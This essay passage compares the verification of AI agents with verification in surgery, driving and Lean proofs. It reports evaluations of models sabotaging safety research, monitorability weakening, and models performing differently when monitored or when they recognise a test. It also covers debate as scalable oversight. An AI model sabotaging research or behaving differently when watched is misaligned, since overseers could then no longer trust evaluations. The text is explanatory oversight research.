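A model that recognises a test may behave exactly as it would have anyway, but the possibility that it behaves differently changes how to read a good result. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) examined whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants, and found no confirmed case. This is reassuring about the models' behaviour in the simulated laboratory, but it is reassuring about a real one only to the extent that the models couldn't tell the difference. Two of the models also frequently refused some of the work, and a refused task doesn't show what a model would have done if it had taken part.

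Evaluators can also watch agents in real use, the approach the exhaust researchers took. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that AISI's tests indicate many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news report on the work, adds that models sometimes perform differently when they are monitored. Developers often use one AI model to watch another, which raises the same doubts about independence as using two surgical networks trained on the same videos.

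Burugupalli and colleagues want validators to examine an agent's whole sequence of steps, because checking only the finished work isn't enough either. They give the example of an agent that ranks hospitals for a drug trial. One component reads the trial's requirements correctly and another retrieves accurate past enrolment figures, but the handover between them omits how many patients each hospital can take now. The resulting ranking looks sensible but is misleading. They also rate an agent's risk by what it could reach with its tools and passwords if its controls failed, which is usually more than its instructions allow.

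This second idea transfers best from surgery. A hard limit on a radiation dose works whatever the software does, and an agent without the password to a hospital's records can't easily alter them, whether or not it classifies the situation as a test.

### Helping weaker judges assess stronger systems

Limiting an agent's access can prevent some kinds of harm, but it doesn't show whether the agent's advice is good. Researchers working on scalable oversight try to help people, or weaker AI models, judge work they could not assess unaided. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives the example of AI systems producing millions of lines of code too complicated for people to understand.

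One proposed method is debate. Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested it in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), using questions about long stories. Two AI models that could read the story argued for opposite answers. The judge saw only their arguments and quotations that a program had checked against the text. Human judges chose the right answer 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent without help. For weaker AI models acting as judges, accuracy rose from 48 to 76 percent.

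That is a large improvement, but 12 percent of the human verdicts were still wrong. The experiment also had two advantages that real oversight may lack. The debaters knew more than the judge mainly because they could read the story, and it is less clear that debate would work as well if they were much more intelligent than the judge. The researchers also knew the right answers, so they could measure how often the judges were fooled, which may not be possible for a research proposal or a new kind of software flaw.

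Surgeons might use something similar when reviewing a plan. One program could present the evidence that a structure is the cystic duct, and another the evidence that it is the main bile duct. Researchers would need to test this method with planted errors. It would not help once the clip was closing, and both programs would rely on the same images, which might not show the difference.

### The four questions side by side

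| Question | Surgery | Driving | Proofs in Lean | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone measure the result? | Yes for the shape of a cut and the patient's health; less reliably for choices that depend on anatomy | Yes for crashes; near misses are harder to count | Yes, exactly, if the theorem states what people meant | Yes where a task has a checkable answer; otherwise only by expert opinion |
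| How soon? | Minutes for a cut, years for some outcomes | At once for most crashes | Usually seconds to hours | Seconds for some code, years for a research direction |
| How many comparable cases are there? | Often fewer than a few hundred for one autonomous robot | Hundreds of millions of miles, but far fewer in unusual conditions | One check is enough for each proof | Thousands of runs a day, but tasks vary widely |
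| Does the system behave the same when tested? | The robot should, if patients and software match; the supervising surgeon may be more alert | It should, if roads and software match | It makes no difference, because the kernel checks the proof itself | Not necessarily, because a model may recognise the test |
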